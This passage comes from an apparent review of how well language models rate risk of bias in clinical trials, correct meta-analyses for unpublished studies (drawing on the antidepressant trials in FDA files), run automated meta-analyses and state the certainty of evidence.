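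Prompts seem to matter less than one might expect. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried detailed instructions, the same instructions with a request to reason step by step, and a very short prompt. Claude 2's overall agreement with Cochrane was 41%, 42% and 47%, respectively. But Lai, Ge and colleagues refined their prompt on five pilot trials until the models matched the experts, and the same experts then set the reference ratings. The models' high scores may therefore partly reflect a prompt fitted to those experts' way of judging.

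The information that the model and the reviewers each have matters more. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, objects that Claude 2 had only the main article and a compressed protocol or registry entry, while Cochrane's reviewers could consult everything available. The study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports this objection. The study's own three reviewers rated the trials from the main text alone, as Claude did. Judging selection of the reported result depends heavily on the protocol, and on this domain Claude agreed with these reviewers 94% of the time but with Cochrane's only 74%.

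In 2025, the four models in the preregistered study searched for trial protocols themselves but failed to retrieve public ones, even after correctly identifying the trials' registration numbers. When Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the reviewers' ratings for selective reporting wherever the protocol was missing, overall agreement stayed low, with o3's kappa going from 0.06 to 0.05 and DeepSeek's from 0.12 to 0.19. Missing protocols were therefore not the main reason for the poor overall ratings, though a system that reads the registry directly could still help with rating selective reporting.

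### Which domains are hardest?

Models have the most trouble judging deviations from the intended treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the researchers' own reviewers on this domain 65% of the time for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, compared with 76% to 94% in the other four domains. In the 50-trial study, o3's kappa with a new panel of human reviewers was 0.03 for deviations and 0.43 for randomisation. o3-mini-high was least accurate on randomisation (62%), but it found only 43% of the problems with deviations.

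The deviations domain requires a judgement about whether people departed from the protocol because they were in a trial, which papers seldom discuss. Claude 2 sometimes rated a trial as "some concerns" because it was unblinded, when Cochrane's reviewers thought deviations were unlikely. People find this domain difficult too. In the study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreement among the reviewers was 0.27 for deviations and between 0.58 and 0.87 in the other four domains.

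*Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar pattern on a larger set of tests. Its benchmark, RoBBR, uses reviewers' ratings of about 700 papers under both tools. It scores models by macro-F1, which counts each of the three ratings equally however rare it is, so a model that always gave the same rating could score at most 33%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in versions from mid-2024, both averaged about 42%. They scored 51% and 53% on how patients were assigned to groups, but only about 34% on selective reporting and 33% to 34% on deviations.

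On four of the easier items, the two models scored 66% and 68%, only slightly better than the 57% scored by RobotReviewer, a much older program. The margins of error were wide. A keyword often gives the answer to these items. For instance, if a paper mentions opaque envelopes, the researchers probably concealed the allocation properly.

### Finding the evidence and judging it

A model can misjudge a trial's risk of bias by overlooking the relevant passage or by drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Lai, Lin and Liu attributed 55 of o3-mini-high's 74 wrong domain ratings to judgement and 19 to misread or missing information.

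The 2023 models repeatedly made one such error. The prompt told them to answer "probably no" to whether the method of generating the random sequence was adequate if the paper didn't describe it. In 30 of their 38 errors on this item, the models wrote that the paper gave no details and then answered "probably yes". Lai, Ge and colleagues think the word "random" in the paper made the models more likely to rate the risk of bias as low.

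A hospital's name can have the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (2026) reports that GPT-4o often approved a trial's randomisation because the trial report called it a "prospective RCT" or the trial took place at a well-known hospital, even if the report did not mention concealment. Cochrane's reviewers sometimes reason similarly. In one review that Huang, Lai and colleagues quote, they assumed that a trial had concealed its allocation because an experienced investigator and trial network had run it. RoB 2 allows this inference in limited cases, but a hospital's fame is much weaker evidence than a trials unit's record.

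Wang, Cao and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by first having a model pick out sentences and then having a model rate the trial from those sentences alone. GPT-4o scored 31.5% with sentences picked by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40.3% with its own, and 46.1% with sentences matched to the reviewers' written reasons. Claude scored 49.4% with the matched sentences. Better evidence helped, but both models stayed below 50% even with the right sentences, so a search tool that finds the right passage would solve only part of the problem.

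### Other tools and other kinds of study

A simpler tool might suit models better. ROBUST-RCT, published in 2025, has six core items and is meant to be easy enough for junior reviewers. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) compared four models in May 2025 with the consensus of three medical students. Agreement (AC2) was 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, 0.65 for Qwen3-235B, 0.60 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1.

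These figures look much better than those for RoB 2, but they come from only nine trials. They also include generous partial credit. A rating one step away from the students' counted as about 83% correct, and a rating two steps away counted as 50%. Before the students reached a consensus, their agreement with one another was 0.49, but that figure is a form of kappa that gives no partial credit, so it cannot serve as a benchmark for the models.

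For studies without randomisation, reviewers often use ROBINS-I, which also covers problems such as confounding, where the people who received the treatment differed from the others to begin with. In an early test with this tool, *Integrating large language models in systematic reviews*, Hasan, Saadi and colleagues measured an overall kappa of only 0.13 between GPT-4 and human reviewers. In 2026, Wang, Murad and Rajjo published a larger comparison of Claude, Gemini and GPT on 171 studies. They used only ratings on which two independent human teams had agreed, which should have removed many of the ambiguous cases and made the test easier, and they scored a model only where it had given the same rating twice. Even so, Gemini's overall ratings matched the reviewers' for 40% of the studies and GPT's for 23%, which disagreement among reviewers cannot explain.

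### Are reviewers a sound yardstick?

With RoB 2, however, disagreement among reviewers can explain some of the low scores. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite a study by Minozzi and colleagues in which four people independently rated 70 trials. The kappa for their overall ratings was 0.16, below the 0.22 between Claude 2 and Cochrane. For the older tool, Sahu gives a kappa of 0.02 between Cochrane's reviewers and outside reviewers. If the reference ratings are this unreliable, we can't tell from a low score whether the model or the reference was wrong.

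Rose and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o's 51% agreement is well above that reported for some human reviewers, because earlier estimates range from 16% to 81%. That comparison may be mistaken, because two people choosing at random among three ratings would agree about 33% of the time. The 16% looks more like a kappa of 0.16 than a percentage.

To test how reliable the published ratings were, Gandhi and colleagues had a panel of three reviewers assess the same 50 trials as o3 without knowing those ratings. The panel settled its differences by discussion. It matched the original reviewers on 54% of the trials (kappa 0.36), while o3 matched the panel on 46% (kappa 0.23) and the original reviewers on 36% (kappa 0.14). The two groups of people agreed with each other more than o3 agreed with either, but with 50 trials the gap between kappas of 0.36 and 0.23 could be due to chance.

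The panel's ratings could not easily have replaced the published ones either. The panel rated 11 trials as high risk, while the original reviewers rated six. o3 rated five of the panel's 11 as high risk, along with 12 trials that the panel did not. In one extreme case, o3 rated four of the five domains as high risk for a 2020 trial that both the panel and the original reviewers had rated low risk in every domain.

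Lai, Lin and Liu found an apparent typing error in the Cochrane ratings they used as the reference for one trial. Correcting it raised the model's accuracy on deviations by about three percentage points in one run and lowered it by the same amount in the other, where the model's rating had matched the error.

Some disagreements can be settled by rereading the paper. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues did this for the 18 cases where Claude 2 and Cochrane were split between "low" and "high" risk. They sided with Cochrane in six and with Claude 2 in none. In the other 12 they agreed with neither and would have chosen "some concerns".

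Reviewers can also become more consistent. In a second study by Minozzi and colleagues, four raters wrote instructions for applying RoB 2 to one medical topic, and their kappa rose from −0.15 in a practice round to 0.42. For a fair comparison, researchers could give a model and a trained panel the same topic-specific instructions and documents, then re-examine their disagreements without knowing which rating came from the model.

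### Is a consistent model useful even if it disagrees?

One argument for using models anyway is that they apply the same standard to every trial, which Huang, Lai and colleagues suggest could reduce inconsistency among reviewers. In a second run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated 85% of its answers and o3-mini-high repeated 89% of its domain ratings. Claude took about two minutes per trial, while the human reviewers took 31.5.

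Not every model is so consistent. When the four models in the preregistered study repeated their RoB 2 ratings, their agreement with their own earlier ratings was only 0.34 to 0.52 (kappa). GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 62% of its judgements. The figure was 90% for conflicts of interest, which the tool for environmental studies treats as a separate domain. A model can evidently apply a rule about funding fairly consistently when the tool includes one.

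But consistent ratings can still be wrong. Claude gave the same ROBINS-I rating twice for 80% to 98% of the studies, depending on the domain, and matched the reviewers' ratings for only 14% to 69%.

A consistent error can do more harm than a random one. Suppose two reviewers each independently overlook a certain flaw 20% of the time. Both will miss it in only 4% of trials, and when just one does, they will notice that they disagree. If a model always misreads the flaw, running it again will not reveal the problem. Taking the most common of GPT-5-mini's five ratings, for example, made little difference to its agreement with reviewers.

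A consistent error is also easier to correct, if someone has measured it. A team that knows its model approves any trial described as "random" can check randomisation by hand. The team would need to measure again for each new model, because newer models may err in the opposite direction.

Using two different models guards against errors better than running the same model twice. In the 2023 test, ChatGPT and Claude produced 1,200 ratings in total. Lai, Ge and colleagues found only five cases in which both models rated the same item wrongly in both runs even though their stated reasons were correct.

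Review teams are already pairing people with models. For *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication* (2026), one person and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each study independently, and the person then re-examined every rating where they differed. This catches errors that only one of them makes but misses any they share, such as accepting a vague description of randomisation.

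### Could the models have seen the answers?

Cochrane publishes its reviewers' ratings, often with a written reason for each, so a model may have read the reference answers during training. To make recall less likely, Eisele-Metzger and colleagues described the RoB 2 method in their main prompt without naming it. Their very short prompt, which gave the model more opportunity to rely on memory, raised overall agreement from 41% to 47% but lowered kappa from 0.22 to 0.19, so there is no clear sign that recall helped.

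The low scores suggest that these models had not memorised many published ratings, and so does a comparison with new ratings by the researchers' own reviewers, which no model can have seen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average agreement across the domains was 74% with these reviewers and 65% with Cochrane, and o3 also agreed more with the new ratings than with the published ones. If the models had mainly recalled published answers, they should have agreed more with the published ratings.

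This does not rule out some recall. The new reviewers for the Claude study had the same limited information as the model, and the researchers had adjusted the prompt to match their ratings on six other trials. Both could have raised agreement enough to hide any advantage the model gained from memory. Recall may also matter more for newer models, because Fezzi found that several models from 2026 recognised many cancer trials from the design alone.

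A cleaner test would have a panel rate previously unrated trials after the model's training cutoff. Choosing recent reviews is not enough, because reviewers often carry ratings over from an earlier version of the same review.

### What do newer models do better?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the latest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, against reviewers using RoB 2. The newest models with detailed results are in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven others. Its RoB 2 test measured whether a model's ratings followed from its own answers to questions about the trial, so a model could score perfectly even if all those answers were wrong.

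The newest models could follow the form. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered or skipped follow-up questions 98.9% of the time, and its overall rating followed from its domain ratings 99.6% of the time. The models were less reliable at getting from the signalling questions to the domain ratings. Their domain ratings matched those from RoB 2's algorithm in 87.6% of cases for Gemini and about 79% for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

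Gemini 3.1 Pro's whole chain of ratings was consistent in only 45% of cases, which Huang, Tang and colleagues call a "catastrophic" build-up of errors. Most of the inconsistency comes from the domain covering deviations from the intended treatment, where Gemini's ratings followed from its answers 58% of the time. The rate was 88% for missing data and 95% to 99% in the other three domains. Multiplying the five rates gives about 47%, close to the observed 45%. If the rate for deviations had also been 88%, the product would have been about 71%.

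A short program can remove this kind of error by calculating the domain rating from the model's answers. Huang, Lai and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 20 trials where the question was the effect of following the treatment. Agreement with their reviewers rose from 55% to 95% on deviations and from 70% to 90% on the overall rating. These gains are less impressive than they look because the reviewers rated 19 of the 20 trials as high risk for deviations and all 20 as high risk overall. Where the question was the effect of being assigned to a treatment, the ratings varied more, and the program raised agreement on deviations only from 65% to 67.5%.

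The program cannot correct wrong answers. Huang, Tang and colleagues also had the models rate trials with RoB 1 and quote the text that supported each rating. When the models quoted almost the same text as the reviewers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating still differed from the reviewers' 19% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 26% and GPT 5.1's 27%. The models also often gave the same rating as the reviewers but quoted different text. The researchers call these "blind guesses", which may be too harsh because a paper can contain more than one passage that supports a rating.

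Better general models may reduce these errors. Another approach is to train a model specifically for this task, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did with an open model in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*.

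## Can models correct a meta-analysis for studies that were never published?

Even a model that rates every published trial's risk of bias correctly will overestimate a treatment's effect if the disappointing trials are missing. Reviewers who suspect this can lower their GRADE rating and also use statistics to estimate how the missing trials would have changed the pooled result. The calculation is easy for a computer, but a model that does it flawlessly may still be poor at the harder tasks of choosing a correction that suits the data and suspecting that trials are missing when the question doesn't mention it.

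### How reviewers pool studies

Each study supplies an effect size and a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. Larger studies have smaller standard errors. Inverse-variance pooling weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, so halving the standard error quadruples the weight. The table shows three invented trials of the same drug.

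| Trial | Effect size | Standard error | Weight | Smallest significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.62 | 0.30 | 11.1 | 0.59 |
| Medium | 0.48 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.39 |
| Large | 0.34 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.20 |

The pooled effect is (11.1 × 0.62 + 25 × 0.48 + 100 × 0.34) / 136.1, or about 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.56.

This calculation assumes that the drug has the same true effect in every trial. A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true effect vary by adding the same between-trial variance to each squared standard error, which makes the weights more equal. If true effects typically differed by 0.2 between trials, the pooled estimate would rise to 0.44, because the small trial would get more weight. Random-effects pooling is therefore more sensitive to exaggerated results in small trials.

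### Why large effects in small studies are suspicious

A result is usually called statistically significant if the effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The last column of the table shows the smallest effect that would be significant in each trial. If the drug's true effect is 0.20, about half of large trials would reach significance, but only one in six medium trials and one in ten small trials. The small trials that did would report effects of at least 0.59, about three times the true effect. If journals published only significant results, the smallest published trials would therefore overstate the effect the most. *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026), a meta-analysis in finance, uses the same reasoning to test for publication bias by checking whether effects correlate with their standard errors.

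Researchers test for this correlation with a weighted regression:

effect = b0 + b1 × standard error

Egger's test checks whether the slope, b1, differs from zero. The precision-effect test (PET) uses the intercept, b0, as the corrected effect, because b0 is the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. The three invented trials lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.4 and an intercept of 0.20, so PET lowers the pooled estimate from 0.39 to 0.20.

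But with only three trials, the 95% interval around that intercept runs from about −0.20 to 0.60, so the drug could be harmful, or the uncorrected 0.39 could be right. The slope is not significant either. Under the convention that *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* follows, a slope that is non-significant or smaller than 1 counts as "little to modest" publication bias. A reviewer who applied this convention to the three trials would report little bias, even though the best estimate of the correction halves the effect.

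Trim-and-fill starts from a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision and looks like a symmetrical upside-down funnel if the results differ only by chance. The method estimates how many studies on the favourable side lack a counterpart on the other, adds mirror images of them and pools all the studies again. Selection models instead estimate how likely a study is to be published given its result. If non-significant studies seem to be published half as often as significant ones, each published non-significant study counts roughly double.

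### When the corrections fail

The PET regression assumes that effects would not depend on study size if every study had been published, but they may. For example, a small trial might enrol sicker patients, who have more room to improve, while a large one takes almost anyone. PET would then remove a real benefit. Effects and their standard errors can also be correlated partly because the standard error of a standardised effect depends slightly on the effect itself.

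Researchers can sometimes narrow down why less precise estimates differ from more precise ones. In *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor*, Kantova, Havranek and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,091 estimates of how easily immigrant and native workers can replace each other. Less precise estimates suggested that workers were harder to replace, but there was almost no correlation with sample size (r = 0.016), which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because small studies are different. Correcting for selective reporting raised the elasticity from about 13 to 22. At the higher figure, a given rise in immigration puts about 40% less pressure on immigrants' wages relative to natives'.

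The regression can also miss suppression. If journals reject non-significant results but accept significant ones in either direction, the funnel loses studies from its middle and stays symmetrical. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, show that Egger's test can miss a large loss even when the suppression favours positive results. They simulated 300 studies with an average true effect of 0.30, then dropped each non-significant or negative result with 50% probability. This removed 118 studies and raised the pooled effect to 0.36, yet Egger's test was not significant (p = 0.21). PET still lowered the estimate to 0.32 and a selection model lowered it to 0.31, so a non-significant Egger's test is a poor reason to skip the correction.

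A correction can also change the pooled effect of a literature that is already complete. Dan, Nakano and Hoshino (2026), in *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence*, collected 271 effects from education trials commissioned by two public programmes that commit to publishing every trial they fund, so essentially no trials were missing. The pooled effect was 0.036, but PET lowered it to 0.005, which would turn a small benefit into none.

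### The antidepressant trials

To test whether a correction works, researchers need a field in which someone has recovered the unpublished trials. Antidepressants are the best-known example. A company seeking approval for a drug in the United States must report all its phase II and III trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the protocols before the trials start. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used FDA reviews to compare trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what journals had published about them.

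The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that conveyed a positive result, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. From the journals, it appeared that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The pooled effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

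Unpublished trials account for only part of that 0.10 gap. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* calculated from the same data that adding them lowers the effect by 0.07. The rest presumably comes from published trials that reported better results than the FDA had accepted. Fluoxetine (Prozac) is the clearest example. All of its trials were published, but *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* gives an effect 10% lower in the FDA's data than in the journals. Correcting the fluoxetine literature by adding imaginary missing trials would therefore be a mistake, even if it happened to produce the right number.

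In the same analysis, the funnel plots showed no visible asymmetry, a sign of missing trials, for any of the 12 drugs, even though 60% of sertraline trials and 67% of bupropion trials had unpublished results. Most of the plots contained only a handful of points because the 51 published trials were spread over 12 drugs.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. The gap had shrunk to 0.05, with an effect of 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. Companies had also become more open about failure. Of the trials that the FDA judged not positive, journals reported 47% in agreement with its verdict, up from 11%. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. This is weak evidence that the bias has gone, because those are the doses that did well in the trials.

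None of the corrections above would work for vilazodone, one of the newer drugs. Journals had published two trials of it, both positive. Five more trials had failed and were never published. A regression line always fits two points perfectly, so neither a person nor a model could have inferred the five failures from the two papers. They would have had to look for the other trials in regulators' files or registries.

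For another of the drugs, desvenlafaxine, two failed trials appeared only in a joint paper. The paper did not follow the planned method of accounting for patients who dropped out, and it highlighted a significant combined result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two planned analyses, the effect was 0.10 and not significant (p = 0.27). A meta-analysis that used the paper's headline result would be wrong even if it included every trial.

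### How close can a correction get?

In July 2026, Dan and colleagues tested a new correction for unpublished studies on antidepressant trials. They used a data set that Andrea Cipriani and others assembled for a 2018 review, which includes unpublished trials from regulators and companies. They took 83 comparisons of a drug with placebo from it, 71 published and 12 unpublished. They hid the 12, applied the correction to the other 71 and compared the result with a benchmark for all 83. The correction used a statistical program and no language model.

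Their method uses the results of the placebo groups. Trials with more severely ill patients tend to report larger drug effects. If researchers know from another source how ill the patients usually are, an unusual mix of severity among the published trials can indicate which results are missing. The method also needs an estimate of the share of trials whose results are available, which the researchers set at 79% for antidepressants.

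The paper gives two figures for the benchmark, and the conclusion depends on which one is used. The main figure is 0.248, while a plain random-effects calculation over the same 83 comparisons gives 0.285.

| Method, using the 71 published comparisons | Estimate | Error against 0.248 | Error against 0.285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.31 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| p-curve, which uses only the significant p-values | 0.35 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
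| PET | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Dan and colleagues' method | 0.22 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

The new method roughly halves the error if the benchmark is 0.248, but the published result is more accurate without the correction if the benchmark is 0.285. The method's 95% interval, 0.15 to 0.30, contains both benchmarks and is much wider than the bias the method is meant to remove. The researchers took the information about placebo groups from the published trials, so this test does not show how well the method works with population data from outside the trials.

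PET failed more clearly. It would have led a reader to conclude that antidepressants barely work, an error far larger than the publication bias it was meant to correct. Yet in the same paper's simplest simulations, where the true effect was 0.20, PET was off by only about 0.01. A language model that has learned from simulation studies that PET is accurate could confidently apply it to the antidepressant trials and get a badly wrong answer.

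These trials could already be used to test language models, as could others. Of 55 publicly funded studies of psychotherapy for depression, 13 never led to a publication. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* recovered results from some of those 13, and adding them lowered the effect from 0.52 to 0.39. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* reports an effect of 0.47 in published trials and 0.23 in unpublished ones. But as of December 2026, no benchmark appears to score language models against recovered unpublished trials.

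### What automated systems do

Systems that conduct a whole meta-analysis already include checks for publication bias. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4-mini plans the review, searches for papers, selects them and extracts their numbers. Ordinary code then pools the effects, runs Egger's test and applies trim-and-fill. This avoids arithmetic mistakes by the model, and it also means that the model never decides which correction to use.

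In July 2026, the researchers asked AutoSynthesis whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than others, a question that *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had already answered by hand. The run took about half an hour and cost around $1.50. Egger's test, which checks for signs of missing studies, was significant in both the system's analysis (p = 0.006) and the experts' (p = 0.018), so the system reproduced the warning of possible publication bias.

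AutoSynthesis did not reproduce the experts' result. The experts' pooled effect was 0.020 (confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), which gives no sign that the models were more persuasive. AutoSynthesis found an effect of 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226), a small but statistically significant advantage for the models. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the conclusions broadly similar because the difference of 0.123 falls within a tolerance of 0.20 that other researchers have used to judge reanalyses. That tolerance is too generous for work on publication bias, because the difference it allowed here is larger than the 0.10 by which journals inflated the effect of the older antidepressants.

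*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is larger and uses newer models. It is a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. GPT-6.1 Sol screens the papers, and GPT-6 Astra reads them and extracts the data. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on how people perform when they work with AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

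Neither test found any sign of missing studies in that second comparison (Egger's p = 0.098). In the first, Egger's test found clear asymmetry (p < 0.001), with smaller experiments reporting larger benefits. But trim-and-fill added no studies, so the adjusted estimate stayed at 0.53.

The two results can both be correct, because Egger's test checks for a trend in effects across study sizes, while trim-and-fill checks for a surplus of extreme studies on one side. But an unchanged estimate is little reassurance. In Dan and colleagues' analysis of 174 diabetes trials, trim-and-fill moved the effect only from 0.71 to 0.70, even though the asymmetry was very strong. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that trim-and-fill cannot settle the matter. The regression they ran for Egger's test also yields an intercept, which could serve as a PET estimate, but they report only the test. Given how PET performed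 on the antidepressants, the intercept would not have settled the matter either, but it would have shown readers how much the result depends on the choice of method.

People interpret the same combination of results more favourably. In the expert analysis of persuasion, Egger's test was significant but trim-and-fill added no studies, and the paper concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found the same pattern for two of its three outcomes and concluded that the asymmetry did not threaten its main conclusions. A model may learn from such papers to dismiss a significant Egger's test when trim-and-fill adds no studies.

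The design of these systems can also add to the bias. AutoAnalysis excludes preprints, theses, technical reports and unpublished studies, where many of the disappointing results would be. AutoSynthesis classified 19 papers as eligible but used only eight, mostly because the others lacked usable numbers. Authors often give full statistics for a significant result but describe a non-significant one only in words. If that happened here, the system left out some of the less favourable evidence, in addition to what journals had already left out.

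### Errors in the extracted numbers

A correction can be more sensitive than the pooled effect to mistakes in the numbers the model extracts. Suppose a model enters the effect of the small trial in the worked example, which has the least weight, as −0.62 instead of 0.62 because it mixes up whether a high score is good or bad. The pooled effect falls from 0.39 to 0.29, but the PET estimate more than triples, from 0.20 to 0.68, because the regression line now slopes the other way.

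Small studies have this influence because they set the slope. An error in a standard error changes both a study's weight and its position on the line. A common cause is mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation. In a group of 100 people, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so this mistake would make a standardised effect ten times too big.

AutoSynthesis uses a second model call to check each number against the paper and delete any it cannot find there. This catches invented numbers but not real numbers from the wrong comparison, which a separate step has to filter out. For the seven effect sizes that both the system and the experts reported, the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.69. That correlation is uncertain with so few effect sizes (p = 0.085). Some of the mismatch may reflect defensible choices between several outcomes in a paper, but the two analyses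 would still feed different inputs into a correction for unpublished studies, even where they used the same studies.

The system also included a study of which messages people preferred, although the question was which messages persuaded them. An expert who examined the selection judged this an error. Checking individual numbers would not have caught it, because they could all have been accurate.

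AutoAnalysis did better in its own audit. Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked the data extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if Claude missed nothing in those 30, almost 10% of all the papers, about 40 of the 420, could still have errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check and warn that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

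The audit of earlier steps was less reassuring. Claude agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full-text review, although the disagreements after full-text review arose where it could not access the paper. Wrongly excluding a study has the same effect on the pooled result as the study never being published. A team could measure this effect by checking a sample of the rejected papers and comparing their results with those of the papers it kept.

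### Choosing a correction

In the diabetes trials, the estimated effect depends heavily on the correction method. From the same data, trim-and-fill gives an effect of 0.70, PET gives 0.17, a variant of PET that uses the squared standard error gives 0.33, and Dan and colleagues' method gives 0.40. Nobody has recovered the missing trials, so we can't tell which estimate is closest to the true effect. Depending on the method it used, a model that made no errors in running it could report that the drugs work about as well as published or only a quarter as well.

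Bartoš and Schimmack suggest checking whether a correction fits the data before trusting it. They divide each study's effect by its standard error and plot the results as a histogram. Without publication bias, the histogram should be fairly smooth, whatever the mix of small and large studies. A jump at 1.96 suggests that significant results were more likely to be published, and a jump at zero suggests the same of positive results. A suitable correction should reproduce any such jump.

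They applied this to a meta-analysis of 37 trials that tried to change people's behaviour by comparing them with others, for instance by telling them how much energy their neighbours use. The pooled effect was 0.17. Egger's test was not significant (p = 0.64), and the original researchers considered publication bias unlikely, but the histogram had a jump at zero. A selection model that allowed only for selection on significance fitted the data worse than no correction, because it modelled the wrong kind of selection. RoBMA, which averages over many possible forms of publication bias, included selection for positive results and estimated the effect at −0.008, with an interval of −0.174 to 0.059.

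Even RoBMA predicted fewer barely significant results than there were, and there are no recovered trials to confirm its estimate. But the example shows that choosing a method well involves looking at the data, asking how results could have gone missing, and rejecting a method that cannot represent that process. AutoSynthesis and AutoAnalysis do not test this, because their designers fixed the statistical methods in advance. A test could give a model several simulated literatures, each with a different kind of suppression and a known true effect, and score both its choice of method and its final estimate.

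### Doubting a result unprompted

Most people who ask a model about a drug will not mention publication bias. They may paste in a meta-analysis or ask the model to combine five papers. No published test appears to measure whether a model will then, without being asked, warn that trials could be missing or lower its estimate. The results on spin are a reason for concern, because models that recognised spin when asked about it did not allow for it when they weren't asked.

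Lee has proposed a related experiment that nobody appears to have run. Models would review papers with and without seeing records of failed studies. If they found more errors in the methods when they saw the records, that would suggest models can be critical but need a reminder of how often research fails.

The antidepressant data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give a model only the published trials of a drug, ask how well the drug works, and compare its answer with the FDA's data. They would have to disguise the drugs so that the model could not answer from memory. They should also include complete literatures, such as the education trials, to detect a model that lowers every estimate.

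## Do models state correctly how certain a body of evidence is?

Most people who ask a model about a treatment never see how it rated the individual trials, so how far they trust the treatment depends partly on how certain the answer sounds. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists GRADE's standard phrases for each level of certainty. A treatment "reduces" a symptom if the certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate, and "may reduce" it if low. If the certainty is very low, the effect is "very uncertain". In the earlier example of five small company-funded trials of a knee tablet, reviewers could rate the certainty as low, so a careful answer would be that the tablet may reduce pain. A model that writes "the tablet reduces pain" gets the direction of the effect right but overstates the certainty by two levels.

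### When models get the same studies as the reviewers

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested models on their benchmark, MedEvidence, which has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Each question asks how one treatment compares with another on a given outcome. The model receives the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion, so it does not have to search, and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a definite conclusion.

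The researchers tested 24 models, all from May 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Reasoning models did not consistently beat other models of similar size, and medical training mostly lowered accuracy.

The models did worse as the certainty of the evidence fell. They were most accurate when the reviewers had concluded that an outcome was higher or lower, and least accurate when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", where they tended to choose a more definite answer that looked plausible. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism towards weak studies. Prompting the models to summarise each study's design and population and then grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

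Missing information may explain some of the models' lack of scepticism. The full text was available for only 114 of the 329 articles, and the models had just the abstract for the rest. If reviewers doubted a result because staff could see the allocation list, they probably learned this from the full paper, and the abstract might have given a model no reason for doubt. The basic prompt also gave little guidance beyond the list of possible answers, and it didn't explain where Cochrane's reviewers draw the line between "no difference" and "uncertain effect".

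Polzak and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time, and counted a study as agreeing with the reviewers if the model's answer matched their conclusion. When given all the studies together, DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time if every study agreed, but only 41% of the time if none did. They interpret this as a sign that models struggle to evaluate studies critically. But because the model's own answers determined which studies agreed, the 92% mostly shows that its answers were consistent. The 41% is somewhat encouraging, because in those cases the model reached the reviewers' conclusion from the whole set of studies after failing to reach it from any single one.

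### Hiding the published answer

People usually ask a model a question without supplying the studies, and the model searches the web. If it finds a Cochrane review, it can repeat the review's conclusion. Repeating it may be what serves the user best, but it does not show whether the model can weigh evidence. In a clean-room test, researchers hide the review, so the model has to work from other sources.

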